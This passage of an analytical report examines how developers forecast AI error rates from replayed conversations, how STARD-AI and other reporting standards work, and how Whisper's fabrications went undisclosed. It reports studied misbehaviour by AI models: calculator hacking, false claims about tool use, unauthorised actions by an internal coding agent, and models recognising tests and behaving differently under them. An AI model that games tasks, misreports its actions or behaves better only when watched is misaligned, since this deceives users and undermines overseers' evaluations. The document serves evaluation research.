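A few faults determined the average result. The simulation fell furthest behind the other method on fabricated facts, but its lead on false claims about tools almost exactly offset this. Calculator hacking accounted for nearly 90% of the remaining deficit, so without it the two methods would have performed almost equally on average.

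The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI emphasised this result in its announcement and left out the overall comparison, as did The Decoder in its news article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Large changes matter because developers need warning of them, but nobody knows before release which faults will change. Selecting these faults also puts the simple forecast at a disadvantage, because it is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every one of them.

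Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Later they corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. The table gives the p-value at each stage, with low values favouring the simulation.

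| Version of the forecasts | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes not yet seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release therefore did not clearly beat either alternative. Readers can work this out because the team registered its forecasts and published the results for every version.

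OpenAI now includes forecasts in its system cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, it forecast that graders would flag 8.6 replies per 100,000 for harassment. But it could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation so much that the figures were no longer comparable. A forecast is much less useful if nobody can check it afterwards, and OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future cards.

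### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people start having different conversations, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had its own users and then replayed GPT-5.4 on those conversations as well. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / rate when replaying new conversations) × (rate when replaying new conversations / actual rate).

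The first factor measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second how far the replay differs from the product. With a perfect replay, GPT-5.4's largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the replay's differences from the product must have contributed a factor of at least eight.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed.

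Tool use is harder to test because a model that searches the web or edits files needs something to respond to its commands, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore has a second language model imitate the tools. It tested this on coding work by its own staff, using a judge model to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. At first the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure was 42%, so the simulation was still fairly convincing.

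Conversations also change while a single model is in use. For a typical fault, the rate varied more within one release than between one release and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations. They checked their forecasts against outcomes from a two-week window starting a week after release, so a different two weeks might have made some forecasts look better and others worse.

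### When a model can recognise a test

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues had separate runs of GPT-5.2 read whole sessions and class each one as ordinary use or a test. The model classed 98.9% to 100% of sessions from traditional test sets as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

The tests were usually recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the detector misjudged came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

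This matters for forecasts if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. If it recognises a share t of the cases, then

measured rate = t × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − t) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of the cases it classifies as ordinary use and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of a test set as tests, the measured rate would be 0.11%. If it classifies 5% of ordinary use as tests, the rate there would be about 0.96%, nearly nine times as high. Adding more test questions of the same kind wouldn't reduce this gap.

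Those figures are invented, and the detector's results don't show how large the real effect is. The detector was answering a direct question, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not act on that ability when it isn't asked. In the mathematics and coding tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning never mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. However, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Ordinary factual errors are probably less affected than deception, because a model that hasn't learned somebody's birthday can't supply it in a test or in real use.

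Newer models may also recognise replayed sessions more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions. A mix of models had produced the original sessions, so the simulation may not explain the whole gap between them and the replays. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious faults than Sol. The comparison between the models therefore seems sound, but the absolute rates are less certain.

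### Conversations and harms that the sample misses

The main study covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It left out:

- temporary chats and conversations with attached files
- OpenAI's own employees
- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
- Codex, OpenAI's coding tool
- the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models.

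A hospital whose software uses the API would find no traffic like its own in the sample. Users may also save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, which the sample leaves out. The forecasts apply only to the kinds of conversations sampled, and error rates elsewhere could be higher or lower.

OpenAI estimates that the method also can't measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a fault at that rate would still occur 500 times a day. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial testing for rare and severe harms.

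Developers could sample risky conversations more heavily and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This wouldn't help with faults that appear only when people use a new ability, because old conversations don't require that ability.

The search for unknown faults has had one success so far. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught it before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common fault that they already knew about when they ran the audit.

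### Public conversations for outside researchers

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given fault, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

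That is useful, considering that the dataset is free and rather old. A regulator could use it to tell a fault that affects one reply in 1,000 from one that affects one in 100,000, but not to notice that a rate had doubled.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain where this method works badly. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting. They linked six faults, including fabricated facts, to longer tasks with tools. On one measure, the estimation errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other faults.

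Outsiders also can't see the models' full written reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. When this reasoning was hidden, estimates of the rate of misleading behaviour were off by an average factor of 3.1, up from 2.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Anyone can run every company's models on public data, which is an advantage over private data. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge 10,000 replies from each. Eleven of the models also had scores on Petri, a set of artificial tests for serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings of those eleven were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why, but both methods may partly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

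### Factual errors on real traffic

One of the 20 faults in the simulation, "fabricated facts", covers only replies in which the model presents something as true when its written reasoning indicates that it isn't. A wrong birthday doesn't count if the reasoning shows no sign of doubt. A speech recogniser like Whisper would always score zero, because it produces no written reasoning. GPT-5.4's rate of 322 per 100,000 replies, about 0.3%, therefore doesn't measure how often it fabricates facts in real use.

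OpenAI published broader figures in its 2025 system card for GPT-5. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers four models with web access.

| | Claims that were wrong | Replies with a major wrong claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

These figures come close to what a buyer needs because the kind of traffic, the setting and the unit are all stated. The unit greatly changes the error rate. GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per reply, so 4.5% of claims being wrong means roughly one wrong claim for every three replies. Only one reply in 21 had a major error, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor or bunched in the same replies.

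The news site Aigazine reports similar measurements from the later system card for GPT-5.2, based on prompts meant to resemble real conversations. The share of replies with at least one major error was 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. For GPT-5 Thinking, 1.1% of claims were wrong, about a quarter of the share in the earlier chart, but the share of replies with a major error was about one and a half times as high as before. OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the settings, so figures from different cards don't show a trend.

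Factual errors appeared in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's replies, about 20 times the rate of the "fabricated facts" that the simulation tracked. The two figures come from different samples and graders, but a gap that large suggests that the forecasts miss most of the false statements users receive.

The hallucination sections of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards no longer cover ordinary traffic, only conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that error rates should be much higher on these conversations than in real use. A buyer can learn that Astra makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult cases, but not how often it makes them in general. The 2025 chart did show that general rate for its models.

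OpenAI could fill this gap with deployment simulation, which it says can estimate any property of a model in use. OpenAI would need a grader that checks claims against outside sources, which takes more work than checking a reply against the model's reasoning.

### What to do when there is no earlier model

Developers can replay old conversations only if people used an earlier version of the system. Whisper was OpenAI's first public speech recogniser, so in 2022 the company had no recordings from earlier users to replay. A developer in that position has at least three alternatives.

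**Recordings from comparable settings** are the easiest to get. A developer can list the places where people are likely to use the product and collect recordings there with permission, keeping the silences and background noise. The WildChat results suggest that an error rate estimated this way might be wrong by a factor of two or three, and by more if the settings differ greatly. Even such a rough estimate would have been valuable for Whisper. If the true rate was 1.2% of utterances, a hospital given any estimate between 0.4% and 3.6% would have known to expect fabrications every day. A good chance of seeing one fabrication requires about 250 utterances, or about 42 minutes of audio, ideally with each utterance from a different recording.

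**A silent trial** runs the system on live inputs at a real site, but nobody there sees the output. A clinic could record consultations with patients' consent while doctors write their notes as usual, and reviewers could later check the system's transcripts against the audio. This tests the system with the clinic's own microphones and accents without putting patients at risk. It can't test how people will respond to the output, and those responses caused many of the problems with Google's eye screening system in Thailand. It also suits chatbots less well, because what a user types next depends on the last reply.

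**A staged release** gives the product to a small group first and widens access only if the error rate stays below a limit chosen in advance. OpenAI does a version of this with its own staff. When it used GPT-5.6 Sol internally, serious unauthorised actions increased by a similar amount to the increase in its simulation. It first restricted internal use of Astra, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Employees of an AI company are unusual users, though, and OpenAI treats these results as evidence about internal risk more than about the public. The first volunteers for any new product are also likely to be unusual.

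In a staged release, the developer must also be able to see the errors and withdraw the product. OpenAI could do neither with Whisper, because it let anyone download the model. It could have first offered the model to a limited group through its own servers, then released it for download once reviewers had checked a sample of the transcripts.

Once a speech recogniser has users, replaying their inputs is simpler than for a chatbot, because a recording doesn't depend on what the old model wrote. The new model gets exactly the input it would have had in use. The developer needs to keep some recordings, with permission, and have people listen to them. Nabla's practice of deleting the audio would rule this out.

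## STARD and its AI extension: what a study must report

A silent trial or a replay of old conversations helps a hospital only if the hospital can see how the developer carried it out. Most of the flaws described so far can't be detected from the final figure. A sensitivity of 90% looks the same whether researchers enrolled everyone who came to a clinic or compared very ill patients with healthy volunteers. STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, lists the details authors should publish so that readers can tell the difference.

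### From STARD 2003 to STARD-AI

The first version of STARD came from people who review and pool studies of medical tests. At a 1999 meeting of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, a working group discussed how poorly researchers designed and reported these studies, and decided to improve the reporting first. A committee gathered 75 candidate items from earlier checklists, and a group of experts cut them to 25. Several medical journals published the list in January 2003, with a template for a diagram of what happened to every patient.

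The 2015 revision by Bossuyt and colleagues has 30 items, including new ones on the test's intended use, the planned sample size, and where to find the study's registration and protocol. The registration and protocol show what the researchers planned before they had results. OpenAI's registered forecasts of error rates similarly showed what it expected before it had results.

The AI version, STARD-AI, appeared in September 2025. According to the project's protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had come out without AI-specific reporting rules. More than 240 people helped choose the guideline's items, according to Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It has 18 new or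 modified items. *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, another research team's working copy, lists 14 as new and four as revised.

The new items cover where the data came from, who labelled them, how the developers split them for training and testing, and who is meant to use the system. Authors must also state whether the system's outputs are stored and can be audited.

### The mistaken conclusions that each item helps prevent

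*The STARD reporting checklist*, from the EQUATOR Network, is a form on which authors write where each item appears in their paper or why they left it out. The table covers the items that matter most for predicting errors in real use. Its last row comes from STARD-AI.

| What authors report | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|
| Intended use | A test that tells cancer patients from healthy people also tells them from people with inflamed bowels |
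| Eligibility, and whether the cases were a consecutive, random or convenience series | The error rate applies to everyone who will take the test |
| Setting, location and dates | A result from one hospital ten years ago holds in another today |
| Reference standard, and the reason for choosing it | Agreement with billing codes is agreement with the truth |
| Whether the people judging one result knew the other | The two results agree because both are right |
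| Handling of indeterminate results | The accuracy figure covers unreadable scans too |
| Handling of missing results | Patients nobody checked are like those somebody did |
| Flow diagram | Everyone who entered the study is in the final table |
| Full cross-tabulation | A test with high specificity must be good in other ways |
| Confidence intervals | A test that caught nine of ten cases will catch 90% |
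| Origin and splitting of the data | A high score on held-back cases predicts a high score on new ones |

A result of nine cases out of ten has a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to nearly 100%, so the headline figure of 90% is very imprecise. The interval also assumes random sampling, so readers need to know how the cases were chosen, which is another item STARD requires studies to report. Few language model benchmarks would do well on that item.

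Authors must also say whether they chose the cut-off for a positive result in advance. If researchers try 20 alert thresholds for a sepsis model on the same patients and publish the best one, that threshold will probably perform worse on the next group, because it looked best partly by luck.

The item on splitting data helps readers spot a mistake that is easy to make with recordings. Suppose a team has 30 clips from each speaker and puts a random 80% of all the clips into training and the rest into testing. The chance that all 30 of one speaker's clips land in training is 0.8^30, or about 0.1%, so nearly every speaker will be in both parts, and the system can score well by having learned their voices. If the team kept all of each speaker's clips in the same part, the test would measure how well the system handles new speakers. Readers can't tell how the data was split from the number of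 clips in each part, so the report also needs to state the unit used, such as clip or speaker.

STARD-AI also has authors discuss whether the target condition is as common in their data as in the population where the system will be used. This item would have prompted the organisers of the breast cancer contest that Newman and Kohn appraised to compare how common the condition was in their slides with how common it is in an ordinary laboratory's.

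One of the new items calls for details of any analysis of the system's errors, but only "if undertaken", so a team that never looked at what kinds of errors its system made has nothing to report.

### An example of a flow diagram

Suppose a clinic tests a transcription tool that labels each of its transcripts "confident" or "doubtful". The clinic's flow diagram, written as a list, might read:

1. 1,000 patients had a consultation in March.
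2. 120 declined to be recorded, leaving 880 recordings.
3. The tool failed on 40 recordings, leaving 840 transcripts, of which it labelled 700 confident and 140 doubtful.
4. Reviewers could not make out the audio for 20 transcripts of each kind, leaving 680 confident and 120 doubtful.
5. Reviewers found fabrications in 18 of the confident transcripts and 30 of the doubtful ones.

The cross-tabulation follows from the last two steps.

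| | Fabrication | No fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubtful** | 30 | 90 |
| **Confident** | 18 | 662 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that 97% of confident transcripts were free of fabrications (662 / 680). A buyer with the whole table can also work out that the label caught only 63% of the transcripts with fabrications (30 / 48), and that 6% of all checked transcripts contained one (48 / 800).

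The flow diagram also shows the 40 transcripts that nobody could check, which the table leaves out. These came from the worst recordings, where fabrications are probably more common. Depending on how many of them contained a fabrication, the rate for all 840 transcripts is between 5.7% and 10.5%. The usual confidence interval around 6%, roughly 4% to 8%, does not account for the unchecked transcripts. Of the 880 patients who agreed to be recorded, only 752 (85%) ended up with a transcript known to be free of fabrications.

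The diagram shows that 120 people declined, which limits how much their absence could affect the results. It can't show whether they were different from the rest.

### Whether the standards work

Reporting has improved only slightly since 2003. Nynke Smidt and colleagues found that diagnostic studies in leading journals reported an average of 11.9 of the 25 STARD items in 2000 and 13.6 in 2004. Daniël Korevaar and colleagues found an average of 15.3 in studies from 2012. In a separate review, Korevaar's team pooled six comparisons of reporting before and after STARD and estimated a gain of 1.4 items, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.2.

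A before-and-after comparison can't prove that STARD caused the improvement, because reporting might have been getting better anyway. An average count also treats all items as equally important, although leaving out how patients were chosen does far more harm than leaving out who paid for the study. Even so, the typical paper omitted about ten of the 25 items after nearly a decade, so publishing a checklist clearly isn't enough to make authors follow it.

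Studies of diagnostic AI had similar gaps before STARD-AI. In 2019 Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of deep learning systems that read medical images. Thirteen did not report enough data to fill in the four cells of the cross-tabulation, and only 25 tested their system on outside data.

It is too early for a before-and-after study of STARD-AI itself, but one paper already suggests that claims to have followed it need checking. *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation of Glioblastoma*, which studies a system for telling three kinds of brain tumour apart, states that its authors followed STARD-AI after finding it through EQUATOR in January 2022. The guideline came out more than three years later, so they can only have followed a plan or a draft.

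Another team posted its copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* with its study of a system that analyses sounds, but left nine of the 48 rows blank, including those for the intended sample size, the error analysis and whether outputs are stored for audit. The paper may cover some of these items, but readers should be able to use the checklist to find them.

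Journals could enforce the checklist by having an editor check each row against the paper before sending the paper to reviewers. That takes time, and many journals just ask authors to attach the form.

A fully reported study can still be unsound. Researchers could satisfy the checklist while disclosing that they compared late-stage patients with healthy students, used a faulty reference standard and dropped every unclear result. Their accuracy figure would be wrong for any clinic. Reporting lets readers find such flaws, but someone still has to judge how much they matter.

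### Judging a study with QUADAS-2

Reviewers of diagnostic studies usually make that judgment with QUADAS-2, a tool that Penny Whiting and colleagues published in 2011. It covers four parts of a study:

- **Patient selection:** how the researchers chose the patients.
- **Index test:** how they carried out and read the test being evaluated.
- **Reference standard:** how they established the truth.
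- **Flow and timing:** whether everyone got both tests, close enough together, and is in the analysis.

For each part, reviewers answer questions such as whether the study enrolled a consecutive or random sample, then rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. For the first three parts, they also rate applicability, which is how well the study's patients, test and definition of the disease match the reviewers' question.

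A study can have a low risk of bias and still raise high concern about applicability. In Elie and Coste's data, the smear test caught a larger share of cases at a referral clinic than in routine screening. A study at the clinic could enrol every woman who came, hide the smear results from the doctors doing biopsies and lose no participants. Its risk of bias would be low, and its result would be a good estimate for referral clinics. But reviewers assessing it for a screening programme should rate the concern about applicability as high.

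Suppose a hospital tests a transcription tool on its own consultations but listens only to the recordings whose transcripts look odd. The setting is highly applicable, but the risk of bias is high because nobody checks the transcripts that read smoothly.

A buyer should treat a high risk of bias differently from doubtful applicability. A high risk of bias means the figure may be wrong for everyone, including the people in the study. If only applicability is in doubt, the figure may be right for somebody else, and the buyer needs to repeat the study locally. Benchmarks with careful answer keys often have this applicability problem, because their builders can score every answer correctly but choose questions that few users would ask.

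Whiting and colleagues advise against adding the tool's ratings into one quality score, since three good ratings can't compensate for a fatal flaw in the fourth part. If authors don't say how they chose their patients, reviewers can only answer "unclear", which is one reason to use a reporting checklist and a bias tool together. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends this for AI screening tests, pairing STARD with PROBAST, a tool that rates bias and applicability in studies of prediction models.

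### Reporting tools for general AI

Outside medicine, the best-known reporting format is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A card covers the model's intended use, the developers' chosen measures and test data, the model's results for different groups of people, and its limitations. Developers don't have to measure any particular kind of error. In Whisper's card, for instance, OpenAI warned that the model could invent text but didn't say how often this happened.

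Model cards are voluntary and very common, but often incomplete. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of them from Hugging Face in 2024. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. The evaluation and limitations sections, which a buyer most needs to predict errors, were among those they most often left out.

TRIPOD-LLM, published in January 2025 by Jack Gallifant and colleagues, is a checklist for medical studies of language models, with 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Authors who follow it describe the intended use and users, the sources of their data, and the presence and type of errors in the generated text. The last requirement comes closest to a rule about fabrication, because a team has to look at what its model wrote, not only at a score. But the checklist doesn't prescribe a rate, a unit or a minimum number of outputs to check.

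BenchmarkCards document a benchmark rather than a model, describing how its builders made it, how they score it and what its limits are. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines automatically generated versions of these cards with test results and facts about each model. Its website covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, and flags what is missing for each one.

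Counting each combination of a model, a benchmark and a measure as one result, 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. For the median benchmark, the records filled about three of the 28 fields (10.7%).

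That last figure is probably unfair to benchmark builders. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card in the system, so the median benchmark has no card, and some of the missing information may be in papers that the software hadn't processed. The finding about who reports results is harder to dismiss. For 98.2% of the pairs, Reuel and colleagues found results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of those differences will be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error, but a reader who sees only one score can't know that another laboratory got a different one.

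### Official guidance on evaluations

Governments have begun to publish their own guidance, most of it voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft's practices include quantifying uncertainty, sharing item-level results and transcripts, and making only "qualified claims".

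Researchers at Princeton University supported these practices in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), but argued that the draft focuses too much on accuracy. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while an overall measure of reliability barely improved. The researchers want evaluators to report how results vary between runs and how severe the failures are, because in an accuracy score, returning an answer in the wrong format and deleting a database each count as one error.

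A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers public documentation for datasets and models. Its basic template for models requires only the field that identifies the model. Intended use and evaluation are optional, so a developer could conform to the template without publishing any test results. NIST also offers stricter default profiles, but the one for datasets still leaves the sampling procedure optional.

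The draft's definition of a model also leaves out the software around it, such as filters on the output. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting whole systems are less developed. The omission is serious for users because the surrounding software can change the error rate a great deal, as Whisper's retries and silence rules do.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It advises them to define what they are measuring, acknowledge what they leave out and match the conditions of use as far as is practical. It also advises them to check any automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

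However, the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A fabrication rate arguably belongs in that category.

The table compares how these tools treat sampling, fabrication and intended use. All are voluntary, although a journal can require STARD-AI or TRIPOD-LLM for publication.

| | Sampling of cases | Fabrication | Intended use |
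|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Type of series required | Not named; error analysis only if done | Required |
| Model cards | Test data, and why the developer chose them | Developer chooses the measures | Has its own section |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Sources of data | Presence and type of errors | Required, with intended users |
| BenchmarkCards | How the builders made the test | No rate, as the card describes a test | Purpose of the benchmark |
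| NIST benchmark draft | Uncertainty from the choice of questions | Worst-case behaviour, as an emerging practice | Evaluators define their objective |
| Amironesei and Dunietz, basic model template | Not required | Not required | Optional |
| International Network | Coverage and diversity of questions | Propensity tests excluded | Conditions should match use |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. The International Network notes that an appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results also hold in real conditions. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The requirement applies to tests for severe risks from the most capable models, so it wouldn't oblige a company to publish how often a transcription tool adds words that nobody said.

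### One checklist for a system with many uses

STARD assumes one test, one disease (the "target condition") and one kind of patient. A chatbot has no target condition, and nobody could list "eligibility criteria" for its users' questions, which range from recipes to legal advice to computer code. A developer filling in the STARD checklist for the whole system would have to give answers too general to inform readers.

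Long forms that evaluators must fill in by hand also duplicate work and have not been widely adopted, as Reuel and colleagues point out. They therefore designed their cards to be useful even when half empty and to be filled in automatically where possible. Automatic collection makes sense for settings such as answer length, but software can't extract a fabrication rate that nobody measured.

The better reply is to fill in the form for each claim rather than each system. Unlike "this model answers questions", which has no reference standard, "this model summarises discharge letters for family doctors" has a user, a population of letters and a way to check the result. Mukundan and colleagues' proposal to record each claim with its evidence does this. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from NIST, similarly describes a method for building assessments around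 an organisation's own objectives. The documentation templates also allow this approach, since anyone can write a profile for a particular field that makes optional entries required. A group of hospitals could write one that requires entries for evaluation and intended use.

A claim should also state how much people will rely on the output. The Princeton researchers argue that a system with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone. The same test result could therefore support a claim about supervised use and undermine one about unsupervised use.

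Testing each use separately takes more work, but a large developer can manage it. If 300 independent outputs for one use contain no fabrications, then by the rule of three the fabrication rate for that use is probably below 1%. Ten uses would take 3,000 checked outputs. The harder problem is that developers choose which claims to make, so they can report only the uses where their system does well. A checklist can't prevent this unless it also requires them to list the common uses they know about but did not test. Even then, people will find uses that nobody expected, and someone will have to run new studies of those after release.

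## Which reporting rules would have exposed the fabrications

When OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, it could have followed most of the reporting formats described above without disclosing how often the model invents text. To see which rules matter, we can check what each would have required OpenAI to publish at release.

### Eight rules applied to the 2022 release

| Rule | What OpenAI would have printed | Did it have the data? | Would this have shown the fabrication rate? |
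|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intended use | Whisper is mainly for AI researchers, with no tests on medical or legal recordings | Yes | No |
| Source and exclusion of cases | The test sets, the podcasts it left out and the parts of talks it cut | Yes, and it published most of this | No, but readers could have guessed what the tests might miss |
| Fabrication as a separate outcome | The number of transcripts with invented text, out of the number checked | It had the recordings and transcripts but published no count | Yes, for the kinds of speech in the test sets |
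| Results on silent or unusable input | The share of clips without speech that produced words | It had such clips | Only for silence, unless readers also knew how much silence users record |
| Rate per unit of use, with an interval | Errors per clip or per recording, with a margin of error | Only for word errors | Only with a separate fabrication count |
| Results by speaker group | Error rates for groups such as African American speakers | For some groups, but not for people with aphasia | Only with a separate fabrication count |
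| Test in the setting of use | Results for meetings and medical consultations | For meetings only | Only with a separate fabrication count |
| Forecast checked after release | A predicted rate, and later the actual one | No, because Whisper had no earlier users | Not before release, and afterwards only with a separate fabrication count |

OpenAI nearly followed the first two rules. Its model card names AI researchers as the main intended users, but notes that nobody can restrict a released model to its intended uses. In an appendix, Radford and colleagues disclosed that they had used only 16 of the 30 episodes in a set of podcasts. In the others, much of the audio didn't match the reference transcript, mostly where the hosts introduced sponsors. They also trimmed each full-length TED talk to run from the first labelled speech to the last. Both choices are reasonable, but they probably removed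 some of the music and applause that can lead Whisper to invent text. A careful reader of these disclosures might have suspected a problem but could not have quantified it.

Testing Whisper on medical conversations would not have been enough on its own to expose the fabrications. Atwany and colleagues later ran the original large Whisper model on 1,000 clips from Primock57, a public set of mock medical consultations released in 2022. The word error rate was 20.0%, and an AI grader flagged fabrications in 5.7% of the clips. If OpenAI had run this test and reported only the word error rate, as is usual, hospitals would not have learned about the fabrications from the result.

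The separate fabrication count is therefore the leading candidate, because it is the only one of the eight rules that could have shown a rate for speech by itself, and four of the others depend on it.

### Whether OpenAI's own test sets would have shown the problem

Radford and colleagues had seen Whisper invent whole transcripts, and they had large test sets. Koenecke and colleagues later found a fabrication rate of 1.4%, but they used a different archive, AphasiaBank, and nobody has established that OpenAI's test sets would have given the same figure. Later researchers have counted fabrications in some of those test sets, which gives a rough idea of the rate.

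| Collection | Whisper version | How the researchers counted | Clips with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | Large (2022) | AI grader, 1,000 clips (Atwany and colleagues) | 0.1% |
| AMI meetings | Large (2022) | AI grader, 1,000 clips (Atwany and colleagues) | 12.9% |
| AMI meetings | Large-v3 | Automatic search for loops and for words over silence (Zolkepli) | 2.94% |
| Earnings-22 company calls | Large-v2 | People listened to the hardest clips (Barański and colleagues) | At least 2.6% |
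| Earnings-22 company calls | Large-v3 | People listened to the hardest clips (Barański and colleagues) | At least 1.5% |
| Earnings-22 company calls | Large-v3 | Automatic search for loops and for words over silence (Zolkepli) | 0.39% |

The strongest evidence is the count for large-v2, the version behind OpenAI's paid service in 2023. Barański and colleagues ran it on all 57,390 clips of the Earnings-22 collection, but people listened only to the 3,611 on which seven recognisers disagreed most. The listeners found fabrications or loops in 1,518 of these. Even if the other 53,779 clips contained none, the rate would be 2.6% (1,518 / 57,390). Many of these fabrications were harmless words such as "okay", but an AI grader rated more than 38% of them as severe, which is about 1% of all clips.

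The AMI figure of 12.9% is less certain. Atwany and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as their grader. When Barański and colleagues tried that model on their own difficult clips, only 30.1% of its flags were correct. If the same share were correct for the AMI meetings, about 4% of the clips would still contain a confirmed fabrication.

The number of fabrications found also depends on the counting method. For large-v3 on earnings calls, people found nearly four times as many as Zolkepli's program did. The program detected only loops and words transcribed during silence, so it would miss an invented sentence that replaced a real one.

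OpenAI would therefore almost certainly have found fabrications if it had counted them in its recordings of meetings or earnings calls. If 2.6% of clips contain fabrications, a random sample of 250 would include six or seven such clips on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.1%. On LibriSpeech's audiobooks, where the rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in 250 clips is 78%. A developer could count honestly on audiobooks alone and report that the problem barely exists, so the count has to come with a description of the recordings.

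The fabrication rate OpenAI would have reported is harder to estimate, because the studies used different versions and settings and their results range from 0.1% to 12.9%. However, OpenAI published word error rates for its short clips both with and without retries, so it already had transcripts made under conditions similar to those in the later studies.

"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" compares Whisper's transcripts of 25 recordings with transcripts bought from five professional services. A sentence that appears in Whisper's transcript and in none of the other five is very likely invented. A program could easily have listed such sentences for someone to check.

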